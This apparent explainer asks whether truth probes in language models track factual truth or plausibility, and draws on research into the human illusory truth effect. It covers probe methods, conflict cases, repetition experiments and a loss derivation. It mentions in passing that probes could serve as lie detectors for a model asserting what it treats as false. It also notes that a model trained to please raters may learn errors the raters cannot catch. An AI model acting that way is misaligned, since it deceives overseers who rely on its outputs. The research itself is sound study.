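# Do truth signals inside language models track truth or plausibility?

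## What is a truth signal, and what else could it be measuring?

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It writes false statements as fluently as true ones, and a reader often cannot tell them apart. A truth signal is any quantity that researchers read from the model's internal activity or output probabilities and take to show whether a statement is true. A reliable truth signal could flag errors as the model writes them. It could also serve as a lie detector, showing when a model asserts something it internally treats as false.

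Several such signals separate true statements from false ones well above chance. But most true statements are also plausible, familiar and easily worded, so a signal that tracks any of these properties will score well on ordinary test data. People show a similar confusion in the illusory truth effect, where they rate repeated statements as truer than new ones.

### Tokens, layers and activations

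Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trace how a common kind of language model processes the phrase "Mike Trout plays for the". The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a series of layers, each of which recalculates every token's list from its current numbers and those of the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token, and here it might give "Angels", a baseball team, a high probability. The numbers at the layers in between are the model's activations, or hidden states. OPT-6.7b, a Facebook model used in early work on the subject, has 32 layers, each with 4,096 such numbers per token.

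A language model's activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so in "The earth is round", only the activations at "round" can reflect the whole sentence. Researchers therefore usually read the last token, where anything the model has computed about the whole statement should be available. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found support for this choice in Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. They had the model label "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as TRUE or FALSE, then replaced single activations with those from a run on the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". The activations over the end of the statement and its full stop were among the few that made the model more likely to answer TRUE.

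### How a truth probe works

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and returns a score for truth. To train one, a researcher collects statements with known labels, runs each through the model, records the last-token activation at some layer, and fits the classifier to the labels. The model stays unchanged, and the probe never receives the text of the statement. *LUMOS* (2026) uses this method to measure how much knowledge a model retains. For each question, it takes one correct and one incorrect answer. It then fits a separate classifier at every layer and keeps the layer whose classifier does best on a development set.

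Most probes are linear. The usual way to fit one is logistic regression, which gives each number in the activation *h* a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

p(true) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until the outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The weights define a direction in a space of thousands of dimensions, and the score depends on how far a statement's activation lies along that direction.

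A simpler method, difference of means, needs no such fitting. It averages the activations of the true statements (μ⁺) and of the false ones (μ⁻) and takes the difference, θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, as its direction. Marks and Tegmark recommend it because logistic regression can find the wrong direction when the model encodes another feature along a direction that overlaps with truth. Logistic regression then tilts away from the other feature, and so away from the truth direction, because this separates the training examples more cleanly. They also shifted activations along each method's direction to make the model treat false statements as true, or true ones as false. Difference of means had more effect than the alternatives in seven of eight conditions.

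Researchers disagree about whether a single direction is enough. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports nearly identical layer-by-layer curves for linear and non-linear probes in three model families, with accuracies of at least 80% on natural-language benchmarks. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) found that a small neural network beat the best linear probe by 0.05 to 0.10 AUC in three smaller models, on questions similar to its training data.

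AUC, the standard score for a probe, is the chance that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Suppose a probe gives three true statements scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.6 and 0.2. It orders five of the six possible true–false pairs correctly, so its AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the threshold between "true" and "false", so a probe can rank well but classify badly. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) tested a probe on 245 statements that OPT-6.7b had written. At one layer the AUC was 0.76, but accuracy was only 64% with a threshold of 0.5. Raising the threshold to about 0.88 increased accuracy to 71%.

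### Signals taken from the output

Other truth signals use only the probabilities that the model outputs, not its activations. The most direct is the probability of the whole sentence, which is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. This product is a poor guide to truth. Azaria and Mitchell found that OPT-6.7b gave "Humans don't need water" a probability about 400,000 times higher than "H2O is water, which is essential for humans". The second sentence is longer, and each additional token multiplies the product by a number below one.

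Perplexity corrects for length. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, it is

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

which is the same as e raised to the average of −ln pᵢ. If every token has probability 1/10, a five-token sentence has a total probability of one in 100,000 and a ten-token sentence one in ten billion, but both have a perplexity of 10. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The correction does nothing about rare words or odd spelling. In the same test, misspelling "Durant" as "Duarnt" in the sentence "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" cut its probability from about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.5 × 10⁻²¹, with no change in what it asserts. The probe's score fell much less, from 0.99 to 0.71.

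A third output signal comes from asking the model whether an answer is true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave a model a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to (A). In their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, answers with a P(True) above one half were correct far more often than answers in general. P(True) also depends on the prompt. Without worked examples, it mostly stayed near 50% and poorly matched the actual rate of correct answers. Models also graded their own answers less well than answers from elsewhere, perhaps because a model tends to rate an answer it has just produced as plausible.

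### The first probing papers

Asking has an obvious weakness if the model's words are the thing in doubt. A model that imitates human text may repeat human misconceptions, and one that learns to please human raters may learn to produce errors that they cannot detect. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed to go around both the words and the human labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a yes–no question and writes it out twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No". It then looks for a direction in the activations that gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ such that the following loss is small:

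[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term requires the two probabilities to sum to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second prevents the method from assigning a probability of one half to everything. The method uses no labels. Averaged over ten datasets and five models, it reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Adding wrongly answered questions to the prompt lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the method's accuracy on the same model stayed above 80%.

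Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 statements, labelled true or false, on six topics such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained a small neural network on a language model's activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA-2-7b. When they instead showed OPT-6.7b a few labelled examples and asked it whether a statement was true, its accuracy averaged 54%. They also explained how a model might write a sentence that its own activations mark as false. The model generates one word at a time and can't revise earlier words, and few accurate endings remain after "Pluto is the smallest".

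Both papers presented their results as evidence of something like knowledge or belief inside the model. Levinstein and Herrmann disputed both interpretations. They pointed out that many properties besides truth meet the consistency requirement. For example, the probability that a sentence is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it is not also sum to one. When they applied contrast-consistent search to simple factual sentences and their negations in LLaMA 30b, accuracy stayed between 50% and 57%, and the probes had mostly learned to detect the negation. Their concern about the probe trained on labels was that it learns whatever predicts those labels, much as an image classifier trained on cows in grass and camels in sand may learn to recognise the ground. They listed other properties that would have predicted the labels in those datasets as well as truth did, including "true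 and expressed in the style of Wikipedia" and "true or believed by most Westerners".

### Six readings of one score

Most of the dispute since then concerns a shorter list of candidates. Factual truth is agreement with the world, regardless of what anyone expects or says. Text probability is the probability the model assigns to the exact words, usually measured by perplexity, which is lower for more probable text. Familiarity is how often the model or person has encountered the statement, its wording or the things it names. Plausibility is how well a statement fits general knowledge and learned associations, whether or not it is true. Coherence here means fit with the surrounding text. Self-judgement is the model's own verdict when someone asks it whether an answer is correct, which P(True) expresses as a number.

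Truth and plausibility can be correlated closely enough to be mistaken for each other. For sentences of the form "The city of X is in Y", Marks and Tegmark measured a correlation of 0.85 between truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave the text. With "not" inserted, the correlation was −0.63. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model's most probable country is still France, which makes the sentence false.

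The table below lists five everyday statements. The entries are common-sense assignments for a well-informed model, except for the low text probability of the Aniston sentence. Azaria and Mitchell measured that one and found that OPT-6.7b assigned "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress" a probability about 400 times higher. Any two columns differ in at least one row, so any two readings give different results for at least one statement.

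| Statement and setting | True | Probable text | Familiar | Plausible | Coherent | Model endorses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sydney is the capital of Australia", in a travel blog | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| "The cow jumped over the moon", in the nursery rhyme | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| "Jennifer Aniston is a female person", in an article about her | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
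| "Water boils at 100 °C at sea level", in the middle of a love letter | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| "The village library shuts at six", in a list of local services, by a model that learned the old opening hours | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

A conflict case is an item on which two explanations of a truth signal predict opposite readings. Some pairs of explanations are much harder to separate than others. Marks and Tegmark concede that their statements, which they chose to be simple and uncontroversial, cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

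### True or false, plausible or implausible

Plausibility is the alternative to examine most closely, because it usually agrees with truth in ordinary test sets. Sorting statements by whether they are true and whether they are plausible gives four groups. The table shows the number of statements in each group for an invented test set of 1,000 statements, in which truth and plausibility also usually agree.

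| | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| True | "Paris is in France" (450) | "Venus takes longer to spin once than to orbit the sun" (50) |
| False | "Sydney is the capital of Australia" (50) | "Baghdad is in China" (450) |

Suppose a detector measures only plausibility, labeling every plausible statement true and every implausible one false. It would be right about the 450 plausible truths and the 450 implausible falsehoods, or 90% of the 1,000 statements, and wrong about all the plausible falsehoods and implausible truths. Its AUC, counting ties as half, would also be 0.90. If each of the four groups had 250 statements instead, the same detector would score 50%, with an AUC of 0.5. A second detector that measures truth but errs at random on one statement in ten would score about 90% on both test sets, so we could not distinguish the two detectors by their overall scores on the first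 set.

Common ways of building a dataset produce something close to the lopsided version. Azaria and Mitchell made most of their false statements by taking a property from a random other row of a reference table, which produced a statement about a whale with a long snout for digging up termites. Marks and Tegmark drew wrong countries at random, which produced "Baghdad is in China." Random substitution seldom produces the mistake that a person would make. When a model writes the text itself, its errors are usually plausible. Azaria and Mitchell's probes classified about 70% of the statements OPT-6.7b had written as true, when just under half were. They remarked that this might hint that any plausible-seeming sentence is treated as true.

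### Three explanations of a mistake

Suppose a probe scores "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true. One explanation is that the model may never have learned that Canberra is the capital, or may have learned the wrong answer, in which case no probe could recover the right one from what the model learned. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, give the example of "The city of Bissau is in Congo". A map shows that this is false, but if Bissau never appeared in a model's training data, the model has no basis for either verdict. A probe with only two outputs will still label the statement true or false, and the researcher will count the result as the probe's success or failure.

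The model may instead have the fact while the probe tracks plausibility, or some other property that accompanied truth in the training statements. The resulting errors are systematic and can push accuracy below chance when that property and truth diverge. Levinstein and Herrmann saw this with negation. Their probes on LLaMA 30b scored 81% to 83% on a set of scientific facts and 37% to 41% on the negated versions. A probe that had found nothing would have scored near 50%. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53% to 60%.

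The remaining explanation is a badly fitted probe. In this case, the activations do carry information about truth, and the training statements were good enough to reveal it, but the researcher read the wrong layer or token, used too simple a classifier or too few examples, or set the threshold between true and false in the wrong place. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object in particular to reading only the last token, since the truth signal may not persist to the end of the statement. Fitting problems also make a score of 0.5 ambiguous, because it can mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe cannot tell.

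Depending on the explanation, the remedy is to use facts that the model demonstrably knows, training statements that separate the rival properties, or a better classifier. More than one explanation can apply. Bhandari and colleagues trained probes on trivia questions and tested them on two other question sets. In one model, Gemma-2-2b-it, logistic regression and difference of means did no better than chance on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure subjects, while a small neural network reached an AUC of 0.65. The simpler probes had fit badly and missed information that was present. On the same questions in another model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the order reversed, with 0.67 for difference of means and 0.57 for the network.

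They also had reason to suspect that ordinary probes were detecting another property, such as the length of the answer. To prevent this, they added the word "True" or "False" to each answer and trained the probe to predict whether the added word was right. Correct and incorrect answers each received both words equally often, so length alone could not help the probe. On Gemma-2-2b-it, the new probe did slightly worse than an ordinary one on the trivia questions (0.76 against 0.77) but clearly better on HaluEval, one of the unfamiliar sets (0.74 against 0.65). One would expect this if the ordinary probe had relied on cues specific to its training set, but the two probes also read different tokens, which may explain part of the gap.

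Bhandari and colleagues conclude that models hold a signal of correctness that transfers between datasets. But the balancing in their design would not reveal whether a probe compares the added word with the answer's truth, its plausibility, or the model's own judgement of it. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) built cases where the model's judgement conflicted with the facts, and found that probes trained on correctness often ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected.

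## Why do people mistake familiar statements for true ones?

Psychologists began measuring this confusion in people in the 1970s. Their experiments separate properties that usually occur together, such as truth and familiarity. Researchers choose which statements to show twice, or to print in a hard-to-read way, without regard to which are true, so any resulting difference in judged truth comes from the repetition or the print.

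### Repeated trivia and repeated headlines

In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) asked college students to rate how true statements were on a seven-point scale. The students rated 60 statements about politics, sports, the arts and other subjects on each of three occasions, two weeks apart. The statements were plausible, but few students were likely to know whether they were true. *That's just like, your opinion, man* quotes one of the false ones, "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies". Twenty statements appeared on all three lists, and the other forty on each list appeared only once. The average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7, with increases for both true and false statements, while ratings of the other statements did not change.

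Researchers measure this gain either as the rise in a statement's rating between its first and second appearance, or as the difference in ratings between repeated and new statements in the same session. Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010), in *The truth about the truth*, combined 51 studies and found that the second measure gives the larger effect. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, give the figures as 0.53 standard deviations for the second measure and 0.39 for the first. People may therefore judge a statement partly by comparing it with the others around it.

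Ye and colleagues covered 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They found signs that small studies with null results were missing from the literature. After correcting for this, they estimated the effect of repetition at 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). If the ratings of repeated and new statements follow bell curves of equal width, a random repeated statement is rated truer than a random new one about 60% of the time (an AUC of 0.60), so the effect is dependable but modest. The effect was 0.46 standard deviations for true statements and 0.33 for false ones, and the difference was not significant.

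The effect also occurs with false news. *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news* describes an experiment by Pennycook and colleagues (2018) in which people found false headlines more believable after seeing them once, even when a warning marked them as disputed. The effect seems weaker for headlines than for trivia, however. Across the studies that Ye and colleagues collected, repetition raised the judged truth of headlines by 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.41 for ordinary statements. One reason may be that researchers usually pick trivia that nobody can judge, but don't select headlines this way.

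### Easier print

When people see a statement again, they may recognise it, read it faster and connect it with more of what they know. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) varied only how easily people could read the text. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which stood out clearly, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which did not. The students judged the less visible statements true at chance level and the highly visible ones true significantly more often. No statement had appeared earlier in the experiment, so a memory of having seen it there could not explain the difference.

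The effect of colour was small, about 0.13 standard deviations, and has not always been easy to reproduce. Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online studies to replicate it in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*. They were interested in the idea that ease of reading matters most when it is surprising, after a run of hard-to-read statements. Schmidt and Heck (2026) cite that work in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* and describe the findings on visual contrast as mixed. The evidence that repetition makes statements seem truer is therefore much firmer than the evidence that ease of reading alone does.

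### Knowledge does not prevent the effect

Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that repetition made people more likely to accept false statements, even ones that contradicted common knowledge, such as "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth". They tested both statements that people generally knew to be true or false and statements that people generally did not know about. For decades, most psychologists had assumed that repetition matters only when people do not know the answer.

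To explain how this could happen, Fazio and colleagues compared two statistical models. Both have three quantities: K, the chance that a person retrieves the relevant fact; F, the chance that they rely on fluency and answer "true"; and G, the chance that they guess "true" when they do neither. The models differ in the order of the steps. If people consult their knowledge first, the probability that they call a false statement true is

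(1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

If they rely on fluency first and consult their knowledge only when they do not, it is

F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

Suppose that people retrieve the fact 80% of the time (K = 0.8), guess "true" half the time (G = 0.5), and ignore fluency for new statements (F = 0). Repetition then raises F to 0.2. The two models give these results:

| | Calls a true statement true | Calls a false statement true |
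|---|---|---|
| New statement, either model | 90% | 10% |
| Repeated statement, knowledge first | 92% | 12% |
| Repeated statement, fluency first | 92% | 28% |

In the knowledge-first model, people say "true" slightly more often but can tell true statements from false ones just as well, and the gap between the two columns stays at 80 points. This is like lowering the threshold on a probe, which leaves its AUC unchanged. In the fluency-first model, the gap shrinks to 64 points because people sometimes rely on fluency even when they know the answer. The fluency-first model fitted Fazio and colleagues' data well, but the knowledge-first model did not.

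Schmidt and Heck tested the two models again in three experiments, also varying the proportion of true statements, which should affect only guessing. They too found evidence that repetition makes people worse at telling true from false. But they could not rule out that repetition only makes people more inclined to answer "true", because that explanation also fits the results if people know true and false statements to different degrees. They warn that F does not necessarily measure fluency, because it would include anything that repetition adds, such as recognition or a sense that the parts of the statement belong together.

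### What repetition changes

One possible explanation is that people recognize a statement and take this as support for it, perhaps forgetting that they came across it ten minutes earlier in the same experiment. *The Trajectory of Truth* (2021) notes that whether people believe a statement is repeated may matter more than whether it is. If so, a new statement should seem truer to someone who wrongly remembers it, but a repeated statement that they have forgotten should not. Remembering where a statement came from should also matter. In some experiments, participants learned that a particular source was unreliable, for example that every statement in a woman's voice was false. Ye and colleagues found that repeated statements from such sources were judged 0.73 standard deviations less true than new ones, although this figure rests on only 16 results.

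The most common explanation is processing fluency. Reading a statement makes it easier to process the next time, and people take this ease as a sign of truth, even if they don't remember the earlier reading. If this explanation is right, anything else that makes a statement easier to process, such as clear print, should also make it seem truer. People should also stop relying on the ease when they notice where it comes from. Under this explanation, the effect could even reverse, with ease making statements seem less true, because how people interpret ease depends on what they have learned about it.

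Unkelbach and Rom (2017), in *A referential theory of the repetition-induced truth effect*, proposed a third mechanism. The parts of a statement call up references, the memory entries that give them meaning. Reading "Osorno is in Chile" calls up whatever a person has stored about Osorno and about Chile, and links the two. On a second reading the link already exists, and the person judges the statement by how many references it has and how coherently they fit together. This implies that a statement can seem truer even to someone who has never seen it before. In one of their five experiments, people were more likely to accept new statements that shared references with earlier ones. Zhou and Ding (2025), in *Repetition increases the perceived truth of inferred statements*, extended this to statements that people could infer from what they had read. For example, someone who has read that A is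 larger than B and that B is larger than C can infer that A is larger than C.

The table gives a simplified version of what each explanation predicts for judged truth.

| Situation | Recognition | Fluency | References |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new statement appears in clear print | no gain | gain | no gain |
| A person has forgotten seeing a repeated statement | no gain | gain | gain |
| A new statement fits well with earlier ones | no gain | gain, if its ideas come more easily | gain |
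| A new statement combines earlier words in a conflicting way | gain, if it feels familiar | gain | no gain |
| People have learned that easy statements tend to be false | gain | loss | gain |

No single explanation fits all the findings. The colour experiments favour fluency, to the extent that they hold up. The inferred statements fit the referential theory best, as does Udry and Barber's argument, discussed by Ye and colleagues, that repeating the same elements does not increase belief when the two statements relate them in inconsistent ways. The effect of delay does not settle the matter, because familiarity and ease should both fade with time. The average effect was 0.46 without a delay and 0.25 after more than a week, but Ye and colleagues found no consistent trend once they allowed for other differences between studies. They treat fluency and the referential theory as compatible, and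 several processes probably contribute.

The three explanations suggest different properties to check when testing a language model's truth signal. Recognition corresponds most closely to familiarity, fluency to low perplexity, and coherent references to plausibility.

### Why ease is often a good guide

Familiarity is a reasonable guide to truth when people have nothing else to go on and most of the statements they come across are true. Suppose half of 1,000 possible statements about a country are true. Newspapers, teachers and neighbours are right more often than not, so a resident has come across 200 of the true statements and 50 of the false ones. A statement that is familiar to the resident is then true 80% of the time (200 out of 250), while an unfamiliar one is true only 40% of the time (300 out of 750).

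Now a psychologist shows the resident 100 of the statements they had not encountered, 50 true and 50 false, and asks about them again the next day. All 100 feel familiar, so familiarity no longer helps the resident tell which are true. A resident who still follows the rule of accepting familiar statements accepts all of them and is right half the time. The rule worked where the resident learned it, but it fails here because the psychologist has changed how statements become familiar.

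Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, explain that people learn to rely on fluency because it often accompanies truth in the real world. They showed people trivia up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another, and judged truth kept increasing with repetition. *Truth feels easy* tested whether true statements feel easier to read in five experiments with 712 participants. People found statements they knew to be true easier to read than statements they knew to be false, but there was no such difference between true and false statements when they did not know the answer. This supports only a limited link between truth and ease, because part of the ease seems to come from already knowing that a statement is true. Ease is therefore least informative when people don't know the answer and most need help judging it.

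If people learn from experience to treat ease of processing as a sign of truth, different experience should teach them otherwise. Unkelbach (2007) trained people on statements in which ease was paired with falsehood. This reversed the illusory truth effect, and they judged the easier statements less true afterwards. *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* (2016) found that people were harder to retrain when the ease came from repetition than when it came from colour. In a second experiment, people who had learned from colour contrast that easy statements were false did not apply this to repeated statements. A lifetime of experience with repeated statements may be harder to overturn than habits about the colour of print.

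The effect of repetition also depends on the question people are answering. According to *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* (2020), repetition can also make people more likely to judge information fake when the context suggests that interpretation. When the researchers left the context open, repetition made statements seem less false. The increase in "fake" judgements is hard to explain if repetition simply produces a pleasant feeling that pushes every answer towards "true".

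### Very implausible statements

Repetition has not always made absurd claims more believable. Pennycook and colleagues found no effect for statements such as "The Earth is a perfect square", which people rejected whether or not they had seen them before. The result suggested that repetition makes a statement more believable only if it is at least minimally plausible to begin with.

Another interpretation, from Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019), is that repetition may increase belief in all statements equally, but a choice between "true" and "false" hides the increase when belief is very low. Suppose that people's belief in a statement varies on a scale from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20, and that they answer "true" when their belief is above 50. Suppose also that repetition adds 5 points. For a statement with an average belief of 50, the share of "true" answers rises from 50%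 to about 60%. For a statement with an average belief of 5, it rises only from about 1% to 2%, which few experiments would detect.

In their study, about 500 people judged 80 statements that ranged from absurd to obvious. They called 52% of the repeated statements true, compared with 48% of the new ones, and the difference was largest for statements that about half of them believed. An equal increase in belief across all statements would produce this pattern, but the pattern does not prove that repetition increased belief in the absurd ones.

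Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022), in *Is Earth a Perfect Square?*, looked directly for the hidden increase. They took the 16 least plausible statements from that experiment, including "Elephants run faster than cheetahs", and showed all 232 participants eight of them, five times each. Everyone then rated all 16 from −50 (definitely false) to +50 (definitely true). New statements averaged −43.6 and repeated ones −41.2. Repetition did raise ratings, but by only 2.4 points on a 100-point scale, and the average stayed firmly on the false side. About 53% of participants rated the repeated statements higher, 19% showed no difference and 28% rated them lower.

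Together, these experiments make a strict plausibility limit unlikely. They do not establish that repetition affects every statement or person equally. Knowledge clearly still matters, since five repetitions did not come close to making an absurd statement believable.

### Judging accuracy first

Familiarity does much less to make a statement seem true if people judged its truth when they first saw it. In the two experiments of *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* (2020), participants who first rated how interesting headlines were later judged those headlines more accurate than new ones, while participants who first rated how truthful they were did not. Ye and colleagues found the same pattern across the literature. The effect of familiarity was 0.42 standard deviations after an unrelated task and 0.10 after an initial truth judgement, which was too small to distinguish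 from zero.

A likely reason is that the question makes people retrieve what they know, so they later rely less on how easy a statement is to process. Another, proposed by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and discussed in *Illusory implications* (2025), is that people provisionally accept whatever they read unless something prompts them to reject it. The protection seems to fade after about two days. General warnings that some statements are false had no reliable effect in the meta-analysis, whereas telling people which statements were false could reverse the tendency to believe repeated statements. Feedback at the end of the first session was the most effective correction, but only seven results support that comparison.

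### Six predictions for a truth signal

If a truth signal in a language model works like fluency in people, broadly defined to include familiarity and coherent associations, it should behave as follows.

1. It accepts plausible falsehoods. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" should score close to a true statement, because Sydney, capital cities and Australia fit together in what the model has learned. Arbitrary falsehoods such as "Baghdad is in China" should score much lower, although both are equally false.

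2. It rejects implausible truths. "Venus takes longer to spin once than to orbit the sun" should score low because the general pattern for planets suggests the opposite. A signal that accepts plausible falsehoods but also accepts implausible truths may simply be too lenient, so researchers need both kinds of conflict case.

3. It rises when a statement is repeated, by a similar amount for true and false statements. The rise may be too small to move a very implausible statement across the threshold between "false" and "true". As in the experiment of Lacassagne and colleagues, the raw score can show a change that the final label conceals.

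4. It weakens under awkward wording that leaves the meaning intact. A rare synonym, an unusual word order or a spelling mistake should lower the score, as misspelling "Durant" did for Azaria and Mitchell's probe.

5. It can err even where the model has the fact. If a model reliably answers that Canberra is the capital of Australia, yet its truth signal accepts the sentence about Sydney, then missing knowledge cannot explain the error. This case matches the fluency-first model, in which ease sometimes takes the place of knowledge that a person could have used.

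6. It reverses if the training data reverse the relation. A researcher could train a probe on truths that are awkward or implausible and falsehoods that are smooth and plausible. If the probe has learned to read ease, it will then reject ordinary truths and accept ordinary falsehoods, scoring below chance. The reversal may be limited to one kind of ease, as it was when people learned it from colour.

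A signal could mark a plausible falsehood as true and an implausible truth as false because it tracks the model's beliefs and the model is mistaken about both. Checking the model's knowledge, as in the fifth prediction, rules out that explanation. Repetition and awkward wording don't change the facts and usually don't give the model reason to change its beliefs, so a large change in the signal from either would be hard to reconcile with a pure truth signal.

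### Where the analogy is weak

The most important difference between a truth probe and a person's feeling of ease is that researchers fit the probe with truth labels. Ease is a by-product of reading, and people have to learn what it indicates. If the activations contain a better guide to truth than plausibility, and the training statements include enough plausible falsehoods and implausible truths, the fitting will favour the better guide. Labels can't separate truth from plausibility when the two always coincide in the training data. Perplexity is closer to the human case because it involves no labels.

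The labels also complicate the sixth prediction. A person whose judgements reverse has learned a new meaning for a feeling they already had, whereas a probe trained on reversed data is fitted from scratch. The probe's reversal would show that the researcher's method picked up ease more readily than truth in those statements, but the activations might still contain a truth signal that other training data would reveal.

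A language model also has no obvious counterpart to effort. People read a familiar sentence faster, but a standard model performs the same number of calculations for an expected word as for an unexpected one. Low perplexity means that the model predicted the text well, not that it processed the text with less effort. Colour contrast has no counterpart in a model that receives only tokens. Repetition has two counterparts, because a statement can recur within a prompt, which changes the model's activations, or in the training data, which changes the model itself. Findings about one kind of repetition may not apply to the other.

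These effects are modest in people. Repetition shifts judged truth by about a third of a standard deviation, and people still rate plausible statements far above absurd ones, however often they have seen them. A model's truth signal could likewise respond to repetition or wording and still depend mainly on the facts. Researchers therefore have to measure how much of the score repetition, wording and the facts each account for.

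## Why would learning to predict text produce a truth signal?

People seem to learn from experience that statements that are easy to process tend to be true. Language models also learn without truth labels. During pretraining, the main stage of training, a model only learns to predict the next token of text that contains both facts and errors. Truth probes still work on the finished model, so something about predicting text must lead it to separate true statements from false ones.

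The probes separate true from false statements using something the model learned in training. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes a test of four kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B, using a dataset of statements about animals. All four reached an AUC of 1.0 on the pretrained model. On a copy of the model with random weights, the same kinds of probe scored between 0.50 and 0.58, close to guessing.

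### Do false statements cluster?

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) proposed the truth co-occurrence hypothesis in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. They suggest that true statements in ordinary text tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax, for example, is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model can therefore reduce its prediction error by tracking whether earlier statements are true.

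For evidence, they used articles in which *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024) had labelled whether each event mentioned took place. Of the 71,274 mentions with a definite label, 2.09% were certainly false. If false mentions were spread randomly across articles, two mentions from the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time. The actual rate was 0.090%, about twice as high.

However, Li and colleagues told their annotators to ignore outside knowledge, so these labels record whether the text says an event happened, not whether the text is true. In a sentence about a driver who was unable to stop in time, the event "stop" is labeled certainly false, though the sentence may well be true. The figures show that events that texts say did not happen cluster in the same articles. False claims plausibly cluster too, since an unreliable writer rarely makes only one mistake, but this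 corpus does not measure that.

### What the hidden bit is worth

Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether such clustering could produce a truth signal by building an artificial world in which true and false statements don't differ in style or topic. Each training sequence has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute. Every subject has one correct attribute, so "France, Paris, Churchill, British" would be a true sequence.

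For each sequence, the program that generates the data first picks a hidden bit. With probability ρ, the bit is "true" and both attributes are correct. Otherwise, the program draws both attributes at random from the full list of 512. The model never sees the bit, but whether the first attribute is correct almost always reveals it, because a random draw is correct only one time in 512.

We can work out how much the bit helps the model predict the second attribute. The loss on a prediction is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is zero if that probability was 100% and one bit if it was 50%. Suppose the model has memorised every correct attribute, and the number of attributes, A, is large enough that we can ignore random draws that happen to be correct.

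If the model knows the bit, a true sequence costs nothing. A false one costs log₂ A, because all attributes are equally likely. The average cost is

(1 − ρ) log₂ A

If the model does not know the bit, the best it can do is give the correct attribute a probability of about ρ and divide the remaining 1 − ρ among all A attributes. A true sequence then costs log₂(1/ρ), and a false one costs log₂ A + log₂(1/(1 − ρ)). The average cost is

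ρ log₂(1/ρ) + (1 − ρ) log₂(1/(1 − ρ)) + (1 − ρ) log₂ A

Subtracting the first average from the second leaves the benefit of knowing the bit:

H(ρ) = ρ log₂(1/ρ) + (1 − ρ) log₂(1/(1 − ρ))

This is the binary entropy of ρ, a standard measure of how uncertain a yes–no outcome is. The table gives it for three values of ρ.

| Share of true sequences (ρ) | Extra cost of a true sequence without the bit | Extra cost of a false sequence without the bit | Average benefit of the bit |
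|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 0.8 | 0.32 bits | 2.32 bits | 0.72 bits |
| 0.99 | 0.01 bits | 6.64 bits | 0.08 bits |

The benefit is greatest when true and false sequences are equally common. When 99% of sequences are true, the model is nearly always right to expect the correct attribute, so the bit seldom matters, though the model's loss on each false sequence is then high.

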